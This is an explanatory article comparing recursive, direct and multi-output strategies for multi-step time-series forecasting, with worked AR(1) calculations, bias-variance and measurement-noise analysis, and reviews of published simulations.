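# Recursive, direct and multi-output forecasting: which is most accurate on short and noisy series

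## The three strategies and the sources of forecast error

Multi-step forecasting means predicting several future values of a time series, a sequence of measurements in order of time. A shop that orders stock four weeks ahead, for instance, needs four weekly sales forecasts. Many forecasting models regress a value on the values just before it, which gives a forecast of only the next value. There are three main strategies for forecasting further ahead. The recursive strategy, which economists call iterated, fits one model of the next value and feeds each forecast back in as an input for the following one. The direct strategy fits a separate model for each future step and uses only observed values as inputs. The multi-output strategy, which machine-learning papers often call MIMO (multi-input multi-output), fits one model that predicts all the future values together.

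Decades of comparisons have not shown any one strategy to be the most accurate in general. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, cited two earlier studies that favoured the recursive strategy over the direct one and four that favoured the direct. Of the studies they cited on the multi-output strategy, two supported it and two did not. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, attributed the mixed results to interactions among the number of observations, the horizon, the complexity of the model and the unknown process behind the data.

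### One example, carried through

T is the series length, the number of past observations available for fitting. The horizon H is the number of future values to forecast, and h is a single step from 1 to H. A model's lags are the p most recent past values that it takes as inputs.

Suppose T = 50, H = 4 and p = 3, and the last three observations are y₄₈ = 11, y₄₉ = 10 and y₅₀ = 12. Suppose also that a linear regression on this series has produced the one-step model

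next value = 2 + 0.5 × (latest value) + 0.2 × (the one before) + 0.1 × (the one before that).

The recursive strategy needs nothing more. Step 1 gives 2 + 6 + 2 + 1.1 = 11.1. Step 2 treats 11.1 as the latest value and drops y₄₈, which gives 10.95. Step 3 gives about 10.90 and step 4 about 10.75. At step 4 all three inputs are forecasts, and in any recursive forecast all inputs are forecasts once h exceeds p.

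In the recursive strategy, substituting the step-1 formula into the step-2 formula gives a step-2 forecast of 3 + 0.45 y₅₀ + 0.2 y₄₉ + 0.05 y₄₈, where all four numbers follow from the one-step coefficients. The direct strategy instead estimates these numbers by regressing the value two steps ahead on the same three lags, and it fits separate regressions for steps 3 and 4 in the same way. Because the four regressions are not constrained to agree with one another, the direct forecasts can form a jagged path where the series itself moves smoothly.

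Two other strategies combine these approaches. One, the block strategy, splits the H-step horizon into blocks of s consecutive steps and fits a separate multi-output model to each block. It is the same as the direct strategy when s = 1 and the multi-output strategy when s = H.

DirRec fits a separate model for each step, as the direct strategy does, but also gives each model the forecasts for all earlier steps as inputs, so the number of inputs grows by one at each step.

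| Strategy | Inputs for step 1 | Inputs for step 2 | Inputs for step 3 | Inputs for step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive (one model) | y₅₀, y₄₉, y₄₈ | ŷ₅₁, y₅₀, y₄₉ | ŷ₅₂, ŷ₅₁, y₅₀ | ŷ₅₃, ŷ₅₂, ŷ₅₁ |
| Direct (four models) | y₅₀, y₄₉, y₄₈ | y₅₀, y₄₉, y₄₈ | y₅₀, y₄₉, y₄₈ | y₅₀, y₄₉, y₄₈ |
| Multi-output (one model, one call) | y₅₀, y₄₉, y₄₈ | same call | same call | same call |
| Block, s = 2 (two models) | y₅₀, y₄₉, y₄₈ | same call as step 1 | y₅₀, y₄₉, y₄₈ | same call as step 3 |
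| DirRec (four models) | y₅₀, y₄₉, y₄₈ | ŷ₅₁ and the three lags | ŷ₅₂, ŷ₅₁ and the three lags | ŷ₅₃, ŷ₅₂, ŷ₅₁ and the three lags |

Blocks can also be used after training, which is easy to confuse with the block strategy. *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* (2026) takes a single trained multi-output model, keeps only its first s outputs, feeds them back in and runs the model again. Here s = 1 gives a fully recursive forecast, not a direct one. Other hybrids include RECTIFY (Ben Taieb and Hyndman, 2012, *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*), which adjusts recursive forecasts to remove their bias, and Stratify (Green, 2024), which places known and new strategies in one space that a forecaster can search.

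### Coefficients and training rows

A linear one-step model with p lags and an intercept has p + 1 coefficients. The recursive strategy fits only this model, so it estimates 4 coefficients in the example. The direct strategy fits one such model for each of the H horizons, for a total of H(p + 1) coefficients, or 16 in the example.

The direct strategy also fits its models for later steps on fewer rows of data. Each training row pairs three consecutive values with a later target. For the one-step model, the first row pairs y₁, y₂, y₃ with y₄ and the last pairs y₄₇, y₄₈, y₄₉ with y₅₀, which makes 47 rows. The step-4 model's first target is y₇, so it has only 44 rows. In general, the model for step h has T − p − h + 1 rows, h − 1 fewer than the one-step model.

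| Strategy (linear models, T = 50, p = 3, H = 4) | Models | Coefficients | Rows per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| Direct | 4 | 16 | 47, 46, 45, 44 |
| Multi-output | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Block, s = 2 | 2 | 16 | 46, 44 |
| DirRec | 4 | 22 | 47, 46, 45, 44 |

The multi-output model trains on 44 rows because each row needs all four targets. Some researchers trim every direct model to the same 44 rows, and Ben Taieb and colleagues define the direct strategy that way.

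Losing three rows out of 47 hardly matters. But at a horizon of 24, the last direct model has only 24 rows from the same 50 observations, about half as many as the one-step model. With 400 observations, it would have 374 rows, compared with 397 for the one-step model. In *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016) attributed the direct strategy's poor results on short series to this edge effect, and they measured data adequacy by the number of residuals per parameter.

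### When multi-output and direct are the same thing

In the table, the linear multi-output model has 16 coefficients, as do the four direct models combined. If the two approaches also share inputs and training rows, and both are fitted by least squares, they produce identical forecasts. Let X be the 44 × 4 matrix of inputs (a column of ones and three lags), Y the 44 × 4 matrix of targets, with one column for each step, and B the 4 × 4 matrix of coefficients. Least squares picks B to minimise the sum of the squared entries of Y − XB. Column h of B affects only the errors at step h, so minimising this sum is the same as fitting the four direct regressions separately. The solution is B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, and its column h uses only column h of Y. The lecture notes *Multi-output Linear Model* make the same point about any set of outputs.

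When the regression for every step uses the same regressors, accounting for the correlation between errors at different steps does not change the least-squares estimates. Such correlation arises because a shock that raises step 2 usually raises step 3 as well. Generalised least squares takes it into account by weighting errors by their covariance Σ, and its solution satisfies Xᵀ(Y − XB)Σ⁻¹ = 0. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives the ordinary least-squares condition, so the two estimators coincide. Econometricians know this as a special case of "seemingly unrelated regressions", and *Optimal Data Collection for Randomized Control Trials* (2016) uses it in a quite different setting.

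When accuracy is measured by squared error at each step, the best forecast of step 3 is the expected value of step 3, whatever its correlation with step 2. This weakens a common argument for the multi-output strategy, that it preserves the statistical dependence between future values while the direct strategy ignores it. Ben Taieb and colleagues made this argument in 2011, and *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) repeats it. For linear least squares, the argument does not hold at all. Dependence between steps does matter for other questions, such as how uncertain the four-week total is.

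The two strategies part company when the steps share something:

- Parameters. A neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has 11 parameters, so four direct networks have 44. One network with four outputs shares its hidden layer between the steps and has 20.
- Penalties. A penalty on large coefficients leaves the regressions separate if it adds up column by column, as *An explicit mean-covariance parameterization for multivariate response linear regression* (2018) notes of the lasso. Penalties that drop an input from every step at once, or that force B to have low rank, tie the steps together.
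- Settings. A nearest-neighbour forecaster finds the K past stretches most like the present one and averages what came next. With the same K and the same rows, direct and multi-output versions agree exactly. They differ because the direct version can choose a new K for each step.

Breiman and Friedman (1997), in *Predicting Multivariate Responses*, used the correlation between responses to improve on separate regressions, and this cut prediction error substantially in their simulations. The gain comes from changing the separate regressions' estimates, and a single unpenalised linear fit to all the responses leaves those estimates unchanged. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, showed that several popular linear forecasters, some with their own input normalisation, are equivalent to ordinary linear regression on a suitably enlarged set of inputs,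 so although these models are usually described as multi-output, their least-squares solutions are the same as those of the direct strategy.

### Noise, bias and estimation variance

Most of the comparisons between strategies use mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors. Ben Taieb and Atiya split it at each step into three parts:

MSE(h) = irreducible noise + squared bias + estimation variance.

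If we drew thousands of training series of length T from the same process, fitted the chosen strategy to each, and forecast step h from the same starting point, the forecasts would differ because each series gives slightly different coefficients. Estimation variance is the size of that spread. Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the true expected value. Irreducible noise is the spread of the real outcome around its expected value, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true process.

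The noise term is the same for every strategy, and it usually grows with h. If each value is 0.8 times the last plus a shock of variance 1, the noise term is 1 at step 1 and 1.64 at step 2, because 0.8 of the first shock carries over to the second step. On noisy series this term can be much larger than the bias and variance terms. Ben Taieb and Atiya found that it largely hid the differences between strategies in their plots of total MSE, so they compared bias and variance instead, which was possible only because they had simulated the data.

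The numbers of rows and coefficients mainly affect estimation variance. For a well-specified linear regression with k coefficients, N rows and independent errors of variance σ², the estimation variance is roughly σ²k/N. In the example, this adds 4/47, or about 9%, to the noise variance of the one-step model. For a direct model of step 24 on the same series, it adds 4/24, or about 17%, to a noise variance that is itself larger. The formula understates the direct model's estimation variance, because neighbouring rows in a 24-step regression share 23 of their 24 shocks, so 24 rows carry less information than 24 independent ones.

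Bias has two sources. A misspecified model cannot represent the process that produced the data, so its forecasts are wrong on average however long the series. A finite sample can add bias even when the model is correctly specified. In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and colleagues (2025) use "structural gap" for the limits of the model class only, and include all error due to the finite sample in their variance term. Bias figures from papers that define the term differently are therefore not quite comparable.

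### Two kinds of noise

Innovation noise consists of shocks that enter the process and affect its later values, as when a storm raises a river and the level is still high the next day. Measurement noise is error in the recorded value alone. If a gauge misreads the river's level by five centimetres today, the actual level tomorrow is unaffected.

Green and colleagues write both into one model. The true state follows xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + γ·xₜ₋₂ + wₜ, where w is the innovation, and the forecaster records yₜ = xₜ + vₜ, where v is the measurement error. Suppose someone had the true a and γ and applied them to the recorded values. The one-step error would then have variance

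σ²(w) + (1 + a² + γ²) σ²(v).

The innovation enters this expression once, while measurement noise enters three times, through the target and each of the two inputs. When the inputs are noisy, a forecaster can get a lower error than this expression gives by using smaller coefficients than the true a and γ, or by using more lags, although Green and colleagues call the expression a floor.

People often describe a series by its signal-to-noise ratio, but the ratio is ambiguous unless they specify the kind of noise. For example, if each value in a series is 0.8 times the last plus a shock of variance 0.36, and the values are recorded without error, the total variance is 1, of which 0.64 is predictable one step ahead. A second series, whose true values have variance 0.64 and are recorded with errors of variance 0.36, has the same ratio of 0.64 to 0.36. In the first series, the latest value is exact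 and contains all the useful information about the next one. In the second, error makes up more than a third of the variance in any single record, so several past records together give a better forecast than the latest alone.

The meaning of "noise" also differs between fields. The section on very noisy data in the review by Petropoulos and colleagues takes asset returns as its main example, where the noise is the arrival of new information, or innovation noise. Larger shocks therefore lower the signal-to-noise ratio in finance. State-space modelling, the tradition behind the Kalman filter, commonly defines that ratio as the innovation variance divided by the measurement variance, so larger shocks raise it.

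Ben Taieb and colleagues listed the recursive strategy as suitable for noise-free series but did not specify which type of noise they meant. In simulations, Green and colleagues found that the recursive strategy tended to do better when innovation noise was large relative to measurement noise, and the direct strategy when measurement noise dominated.

### The usual belief

The conventional view is that the recursive strategy has high bias and low variance, while the direct strategy has low bias and high variance. If so, the recursive strategy should be more accurate on short series and the direct strategy on long ones.

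The variance half of this claim follows from the counts above, and *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* supports it with theory and simulations in which iterated (recursive) forecasts beat direct ones in small samples and at long horizons. For the bias half, suppose each value is −0.5 times the value two steps earlier, plus a shock. Neighbouring values are uncorrelated, so a recursive one-lag model forecasts the average at every step, while a direct one-lag model for step 2 captures the −0.5 relation. Recursion can also cause bias when the model is correct but nonlinear. If the next value is the square of the present one plus a shock, and today's forecast for tomorrow is 0 with an error variance of 1, recursion forecasts 0² = 0 for the day after, but the true expected value is 1.

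Neither half of this belief is a theorem, though. Recursion can magnify estimation error as well as reduce it. With two lags and coefficients b₁ and b₂, the step-2 forecast multiplies the latest value by b₁² + b₂. Overestimating b₁ by 0.1 raises that multiplier by 0.05 if the true b₁ is 0.2, and by 0.17 if it is 0.8. In Ben Taieb and Atiya's simulations of mostly nonlinear processes, the recursive strategy generally had the highest variance of all, contrary to the belief.

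Green and colleagues challenge the bias half of this belief. For two lags and two steps, they prove that every linear direct forecast can also be produced by iterating some one-step model, and they conclude that linear models have no bias gap. That conclusion is too strong. With one lag, the recursive multiplier at step 2 is the square of the one-step multiplier, so it can never equal −0.5, as a direct multiplier can. Even with two lags, the proof shows only that a suitable one-step model exists, and fitting to one-step errors may not find it. They also trained small neural networks to forecast two steps ahead on ETTm1, a standard set of electricity-transformer readings. The recursive network had lower error than the direct one but varied more between random seeds. However, they trained it on its two-step errors, which the ordinary recursive strategy does not do, so the result is little evidence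 about iterating a model trained only on one-step errors. The belief is best tested case by case, starting where the algebra is short enough to do by hand.

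## A first-order autoregression with the right model

In a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), each value depends on the one before it and on a random shock:

y(t) = a + φ·y(t−1) + ε(t), with φ between −1 and 1.

The shocks ε are independent, with variance σ². The forecaster records every value exactly, so all the noise is innovation noise. The coefficient φ measures persistence. When a value is 10 units above the long-run average, the next value is on average 9 units above it if φ = 0.9 and 5 units above it if φ = 0.5.

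Suppose the forecaster knows that the series has this form and needs to estimate only a and φ. Then neither strategy's model is misspecified, and the strategies differ in accuracy almost entirely because of estimation variance.

Substituting the equation into itself gives the relation between values h steps apart:

y(t+h) = a(1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ) + φ^h·y(t) + v,

where v = ε(t+h) + φ·ε(t+h−1) + … + φ^(h−1)·ε(t+1) collects the shocks that arrive in between. The slope of this relation is φ^h. The recursive forecaster regresses each value on the one before, gets an estimate of φ and raises it to the power h. The direct forecaster regresses y(t+h) on y(t) and uses the slope that comes out. Both are estimating the same number.

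### How far off each slope is

In large samples, the least-squares estimate of φ has variance (1 − φ²)/T. A small error in φ changes φ^h by about hφ^(h−1) times that error, so

recursive slope variance = h²φ^(2h−2)(1 − φ²)/T.

The direct slope is, apart from a few observations at either end of the series, the lag-h sample autocorrelation: the correlation, within the sample, between values h steps apart. Dufour (1998), in *Estimation of the mean and autocorrelations of a stationary process*, gives the large-sample variance of this quantity, a result known as Bartlett's formula. In an AR(1) the true lag-h autocorrelation is φ^h. For positive φ the formula then reduces to a sum over i = 1, 2, 3, … of (φ^|i−h| − φ^(i+h))², divided by T, which adds up to

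direct slope variance = [(1 + φ²)(1 − φ^(2h))/(1 − φ²) − 2hφ^(2h)]/T.

At h = 1 the direct variance is (1 + φ² − 2φ²)/T = (1 − φ²)/T, the same as the recursive variance, because both forecasters run the same regression at step 1. At h = 2 the recursive variance is 4φ²(1 − φ²)/T and the direct variance is (1 + 3φ²)(1 − φ²)/T, which is larger by (1 − φ²)²/T.

With 50 observations, φ = 0.9 and a forecast 12 steps ahead, the true slope is 0.9¹² = 0.28. The recursive estimate has variance 144 × 0.098 × 0.19/50 = 0.054 and a standard error of 0.23. The direct estimate has variance (8.77 − 1.91)/50 = 0.137 and a standard error of 0.37. Both are imprecise, but the direct estimate is worse, since it could easily be −0.09 or 0.65, each one standard error from the true slope. With φ = 0.5 and h = 4, the true slope is 0.06 and the standard errors are 0.06 for the recursive estimate and 0.18 for the direct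 one.

| φ | Step h | True slope | Standard error, recursive | Standard error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.18 |

(T = 50 throughout.)

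Recursion compounds the error in φ, which is where the factor h comes from. But the other factor, φ^(h−1), eventually shrinks faster than h grows. At φ = 0.9 the recursive standard error peaks at steps 9 and 10 and then falls, because any estimate of φ below 1 gives a slope that approaches zero, as the true slope does. The direct slope isn't constrained in this way. Two stretches of a persistent series can line up by chance, so their sample correlation is rarely close to zero even when the true correlation is. As h grows, the direct standard error approaches √[(1 + φ²)/((1 − φ²)T)], which is 0.44 for φ = 0.9 and 0.18 for φ = 0.5.

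Always forecasting a known long-run average amounts to using a slope of zero. At φ = 0.9 and h = 12, the squared error of that slope is 0.28², or 0.080, which is less than the direct slope's variance of 0.137 but more than the recursive slope's 0.054. By this measure, the direct regression needs about 86 observations to be more accurate than forecasting the average, and the recursive one needs about 34. At φ = 0.5 and h = 4, they need about 417 and 48.

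Macroeconomists face the same choice when they estimate an impulse response, the effect of a shock today on later values. In an AR(1), this effect is φ^h at step h. They can iterate a fitted vector autoregression (VAR), an autoregression in several variables, or run a separate regression for each step, called a local projection. *Local Projections vs. VARs* (2021) treats this as the trade-off between iterated and direct forecasts. In *Local Projections or VARs?*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025) re-estimated four published applications, on shocks to monetary policy, taxes, government purchases and technology. Beyond a year ahead, the VAR's standard error was typically about 0.4 times that of the local projection. The AR(1) formulas give ratios of 0.63 and 0.34 in the two worked examples. Montiel Olea and colleagues still recommend local projections to most researchers,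 because a VAR's small standard errors are trustworthy only if its model is right.

### What the noise level does

In a correctly specified AR(1), more innovation noise does not favour either strategy. If every shock were ten times as large, every deviation of the series from its average would also be ten times as large. The slope estimates would not change, because each is a ratio of products of deviations. Both strategies' mean squared errors would rise a hundredfold, so their ratio would stay the same.

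The signal is weak when persistence is low or the forecast step is far away. The latest value explains a share φ^(2h) of the variance h steps later, which is 8% for φ = 0.9 and h = 12 and 0.4% for φ = 0.5 and h = 4. A jumpy share price and a fast-fading AR(1) may both be called "noisy", but the choice of forecasting method depends on how quickly the autocorrelations die away, not on the size of the swings.

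### From slope error to forecast error

Although the slopes differ a lot, the forecasts differ less. Each forecast can be written as an estimated average plus a slope times the latest deviation from that average, so its error has three sources: future shocks, the estimated average and the estimated slope. Future shocks contribute the same error to both strategies, and in large samples the estimated average does too. The table gives each source's contribution to the mean squared error with T = 50, in units of σ².

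| | Future shocks | Estimated average | Estimated slope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.9, h = 12, recursive | 4.84 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 6.16 |
| φ = 0.9, h = 12, direct | 4.84 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 6.59 |
| φ = 0.5, h = 4, recursive | 1.33 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 1.40 |
| φ = 0.5, h = 4, direct | 1.33 | 0.07 | 0.043 | 1.44 |

The direct forecast's MSE is about 7% higher than the recursive forecast's in the first case and 3% higher in the second. The variance of the direct slope is about two and a half times that of the recursive slope in the first case and nine times in the second, but the MSE gap is smaller in the second because the slope multiplies much smaller deviations. With 500 observations, the 7% gap falls to under 1%.

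These approximations assume a large sample, and 50 observations are too few when φ = 0.9. By a standard approximation, the least-squares estimate of φ is too low by about (1 + 3φ)/T on average, or 0.07 here. An estimate of 0.83 gives a 12-step slope of about 0.1 instead of 0.28. The direct slope comes from the plain regression of y(t+h) on y(t), which *Local Projection Inference is Simpler and More Robust Than You Think* (2020) notes has a non-normal limiting distribution when φ is close to 1. Finding the exact gap at T = 50 requires simulation.

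### Theory and simulations by Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann

The most thorough treatment of this case is *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, the 2009 working paper version of Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2011), *Variable selection, estimation and inference for multi-period forecasting problems*. It proves that if the shocks are symmetric around zero, both the recursive and the direct forecast of an AR(1) are unbiased for any T and h, even though both slope estimates are biased. If every shock changed sign, every deviation from the average and every forecast error would change sign too, but the slope estimates would stay the same. Because the shocks are symmetric, the original and reversed shocks are equally likely, so positive and negative errors balance out.

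A forecaster whose slope is too small will on average forecast too low when starting from a high value and too high when starting from a low one. These errors cancel only when averaged over all possible starting points, so each strategy still has some bias in the sense that Ben Taieb and Atiya used, where the starting point is fixed.

Pesaran and colleagues then compared the two mean squared errors and concluded that the difference should be greatest when h/T is large and that the strategies differ little when T is large. In their ratio, the error in both slopes shrinks like φ^h as the horizon grows. This is correct for the recursive slope, but by Bartlett's formula the variance of the direct slope stays of order 1/T at every horizon. The ratio therefore understates the direct strategy's disadvantage at long horizons, although their conclusion about large samples still holds because 1/T also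 goes to zero as T grows. They also plotted the ratio of root mean squared errors for φ = 0.9, steps 1 to 12 and T = 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. The recursive advantage was very pronounced for small T or large h and shrank rapidly as the sample grew.

Their larger simulations are less favourable to the recursive strategy, because the fitted model is no longer exactly right. They generated three related series and forecast the first from its own past alone, although the other two also help to predict it. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances fit against the number of coefficients, to choose up to 12 lags for the autoregressions. The series was highly predictable in one setting (a population R² of 0.8) and weakly predictable in another (0.2). The table shows how much higher the direct strategy's MSE was than the recursive strategy's, over 10,000 simulated samples.

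| Step h | R² = 0.8, T = 60 | R² = 0.8, T = 120 | R² = 0.8, T = 240 | R² = 0.2, T = 60 | R² = 0.2, T = 120 | R² = 0.2, T = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 24 | 40.2% | 6.1% | 2.2% | 12.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

The recursive strategy was more accurate in every comparison. Much of the 40% gap at the bottom left comes from lost rows. With 60 observations, 12 lags and a 24-step target, the direct regression has 25 rows for 13 coefficients. The gap fell to 26% when the lags were chosen using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead, which penalises extra lags more heavily.

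The ratio h/T is only a rough guide to the gap. At R² = 0.8, the gap is 7.7% for T = 60 and h = 6, 4.8% for T = 120 and h = 12, and 2.2% for T = 240 and h = 24, although h/T is 0.1 in all three cases. The direct strategy's gap shrinks as T grows even when h/T is fixed, as expected when slope variances fall in proportion to 1/T.

The direct strategy sometimes won in one group of simulations, where four series formed a chain. Each of the last three helped to predict the one before it, and the forecaster could use all four. At T = 240, R² = 0.8 and h = 6, the direct MSE was 1.77 against 1.93 for the recursive forecast. The AIC had picked the recursive model's variables by how well they predicted one step ahead, but variables further up the chain help only at longer horizons. With T = 60 and h = 24, the recursive forecast won, with an MSE of 2.42 against 3.13.

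### Is a correct model enough?

*Multistep Prediction in Autoregressive Processes* (Ing, 2003) derives large-sample errors for both strategies in autoregressions with any number of lags. If both use the same number of lags, and that number is at least the true one, the recursive strategy has the smaller excess error (the MSE beyond the irreducible noise) at every step after the first. For one lag and h = 2, the excess errors are 4φ²σ²/T for the recursive strategy and (1 + 3φ²)σ²/T for the direct strategy. These equal the slope variances at h = 2 multiplied by the variance of the series, σ²/(1 − φ²), so the two derivations agree.

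Unneeded lags increase the excess error of both strategies. If the true process is an AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and the forecaster uses three lags instead of one, the two-step excess error rises from 3.24 to 6.05 for the recursive strategy and from 3.43 to 7.05 for the direct strategy, in units of σ²/T. The gap between them grows from 0.19 to 1.

The condition that both strategies use the same lags matters. Ing's later paper, *Selecting Optimal Multistep Predictors for Autoregressive Processes of Unknown Order* (2004), gives examples in which the direct strategy needs fewer lags. If each value depends only on the value two steps before, a two-step direct regression needs one lag, while the one-step model needs two, one of them with a true coefficient of zero. The direct strategy then has the smaller excess error, even though the recursive model is correct.

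At three steps, either strategy can be more accurate. Ing simulated four two-lag processes in which the three-step relation happens to need only one lag. With 150 observations, the direct strategy's excess error was 0.70 and 0.89 times the recursive strategy's in the two more persistent processes, and 1.40 and 1.72 times in the two less persistent ones. By his formulas, even the 0.70 ratio lowers the total MSE by only about half a percent, because nearly all of the error comes from future shocks. The direct strategy cannot gain this advantage in an AR(1) with nonzero φ, because the relation at every step needs exactly one lag.

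A strategy between the recursive and direct ones keeps the one-step model but chooses its coefficients to minimise the errors over all H steps. Green and colleagues trained their recursive network this way. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, proved that when a linear model is correct and the forecaster observes the full state, the ordinary recursive strategy has the lowest large-sample error, followed by the multi-step-trained strategy and then the direct strategy. With normal shocks, one-step least squares already uses all the information in the data about φ. Training on longer steps adds accumulated shocks to the targets, which makes the estimate noisier.

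They also found that in an AR(1) the gap between the strategies closes as φ approaches 1. The formulas above give the same result. At h = 12, the direct slope variance is 2.5 times the recursive one when φ = 0.9 but only 1.07 times when φ = 0.99. But this is specific to a single series. When Somalwar and colleagues simulated a system of two variables and forecast five steps ahead, the gap did not close as they raised the persistence of one variable from 0.5 to 0.9 and held the other at 0.75.

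### Does sampling more often help?

Recording a series more often may not help the direct strategy, even if short series are its main difficulty, because h/T stays the same. A forecaster who switches from monthly to daily readings has about 30 times as many rows, but a forecast for the same date is also about 30 times as many steps away.

In the AR(1) formulas, sampling m times as often replaces T by mT, h by mh and φ by φ^(1/m). A series that keeps 0.9 of its deviation over a month, for instance, keeps 0.9965 of it over a day. In the worked example, with φ = 0.9, T = 50 and h = 12, daily sampling gives 1,500 rows and a 360-step forecast. The recursive standard error falls from 0.23 to 0.22, and the direct one stays at 0.37. Finer sampling helps more when the series fades faster, but with φ = 0.5 and h = 4, even the finest sampling can only reduce the recursive standard error from 0.06 to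 0.04 and the direct one from 0.18 to 0.17. Neighbouring daily values are nearly identical, so the information about φ^h depends mostly on how many months the series spans.

In *The Granularity Paradox*, Moreira (2026) argued that finer sampling can harm forecasts because a small error in φ, fed back through 365 daily steps, makes the forecast diverge exponentially. In a stationary AR(1), this happens only if the estimate of φ exceeds 1 in absolute value. Below 1, the estimated multi-step slope goes to zero as the horizon grows, and so does its error.

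He tested the idea on the value of Portuguese public contracts for IT services from 2012 to 2024. He aggregated the data at six frequencies and forecast one year ahead with ten models. Each error in the table is the gap between the forecast and actual totals for the year, as a percentage of the actual total, averaged over eight test periods.

| Frequency | Rows | Steps in a year | Steps ÷ rows | Linear regression on time | ARIMAX | LSTM |
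|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 13 | 1 | 0.077 | 17.0% | 13.6% | 41.5% |
| Quarterly | 52 | 4 | 0.077 | 16.3% | 18.3% | 27.1% |
| Monthly | 156 | 12 | 0.077 | 16.1% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Bi-weekly | 341 | 26 | 0.076 | 16.4% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Weekly | 680 | 52 | 0.076 | 16.8% | 32.5% | 34.6% |
| Daily | 4,754 | 365 | 0.077 | 16.3% | 32.6% | 4.4% |

ARIMAX, an autoregressive model with an outside predictor, got steadily worse at finer frequencies. The error of Holt-Winters, which extrapolates a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, rose from 19% on monthly data to 426% on daily data. The regression on time, which does not use its own forecasts as inputs, barely changed, and Moreira concluded that recursive feedback caused the deterioration. The other results fit that explanation poorly. The LSTM, a recurrent neural network that he also describes as recursive, was most accurate on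 daily data, and the error of XGBoost, a tree-based model with lagged inputs, fell from 21% on monthly data to 17% on daily data. He did not fit any model both recursively and directly, so the differences could come from the strategy or from the kind of model. He also used only one series and, for the neural networks, one random seed. Contract values are totals over each period, and monthly totals of a daily AR(1) are not an AR(1), so even a model that was right at one frequency would be slightly wrong at the others.

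## An autoregression observed with measurement noise

The AR(1) results above assume that the forecaster records every value exactly. Suppose instead that the true series x follows the same AR(1), but the forecaster records y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v(t) is an independent error in each reading. Let λ be the share of the variance of y that comes from x, so λ = 1 means there is no measurement error. When λ is below 1, a one-lag model is misspecified, because earlier readings also help predict the next one.

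Two readings taken h steps apart are correlated only through the true series. If the recorded variance is 1, their covariance is λφ^h, which is also the best slope for a one-lag forecast at step h. The direct strategy estimates this slope. The recursive strategy estimates the one-step slope, λφ, and raises it to the power h, giving λ^h φ^h. The forecast should be multiplied by λ once, because part of the latest reading is error. Recursion multiplies by λ again at every step, although the forecasts it feeds back contain no new reading error.

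With φ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and h = 4, the best slope is 0.5 × 0.656 = 0.328, and the iterated slope is 0.45⁴ = 0.041. A forecast that uses slope b has

MSE(h) = (1 − λ²φ^(2h)) + (b − λφ^h)².

The first part, 0.892, is the direct strategy's error on a very long series. The second part adds 0.287² = 0.082 for the recursive strategy, raising its MSE to 0.975, 9.2% above the direct strategy's. Always forecasting the long-run average would give an MSE of 1, so recursion achieves only about a quarter of the error reduction possible with one lag. The penalty is zero at step 1, 4.9% at step 2 and largest at step 4. It falls to 2.0% by step 12, since little is predictable by then. A linear multi-output model with the same lag and training rows has the same slopes as the direct strategy, so it also avoids the penalty.

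### How long the series must be

The recursive strategy's bias does not shrink as the series grows, but estimation variance does, so the direct strategy is more accurate on any long enough series. Bartlett's formula, with autocorrelations λφ^k in place of φ^k, gives the slope variances. In the worked example, the direct slope has variance 2.57/T and the one-step slope has variance 2.07/T. Raising the one-step slope to the fourth power multiplies its variance by 16 × 0.45⁶ = 0.13, which leaves 0.27/T. The direct strategy becomes more accurate at about 28 observations, when the difference in variance, 2.29/T, falls below the recursive strategy's squared bias of 0.082.

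That figure is rough, because the formulas assume a large sample and a known long-run average. Estimating the average from a short series pulls both sample correlations down and hurts the direct slope more. Roughly correcting for this moves the break-even point to about 40. The table repeats the uncorrected calculation for other noise levels.

| Real share λ | Best 4-step slope | Iterated slope | Extra MSE of recursion, long series | Direct wins above T ≈ |
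|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 | never |
| 0.99 | 0.650 | 0.630 | 0.06% | 626 |
| 0.98 | 0.643 | 0.605 | 0.2% | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.430 | 3.9% | any length |
| 0.7 | 0.459 | 0.158 | 11.5% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.041 | 9.2% | 28 |
| 0.3 | 0.197 | 0.005 | 3.8% | 52 |

(φ = 0.9, h = 4. Entries below about 50 mean only that the crossing comes on a very short series.)

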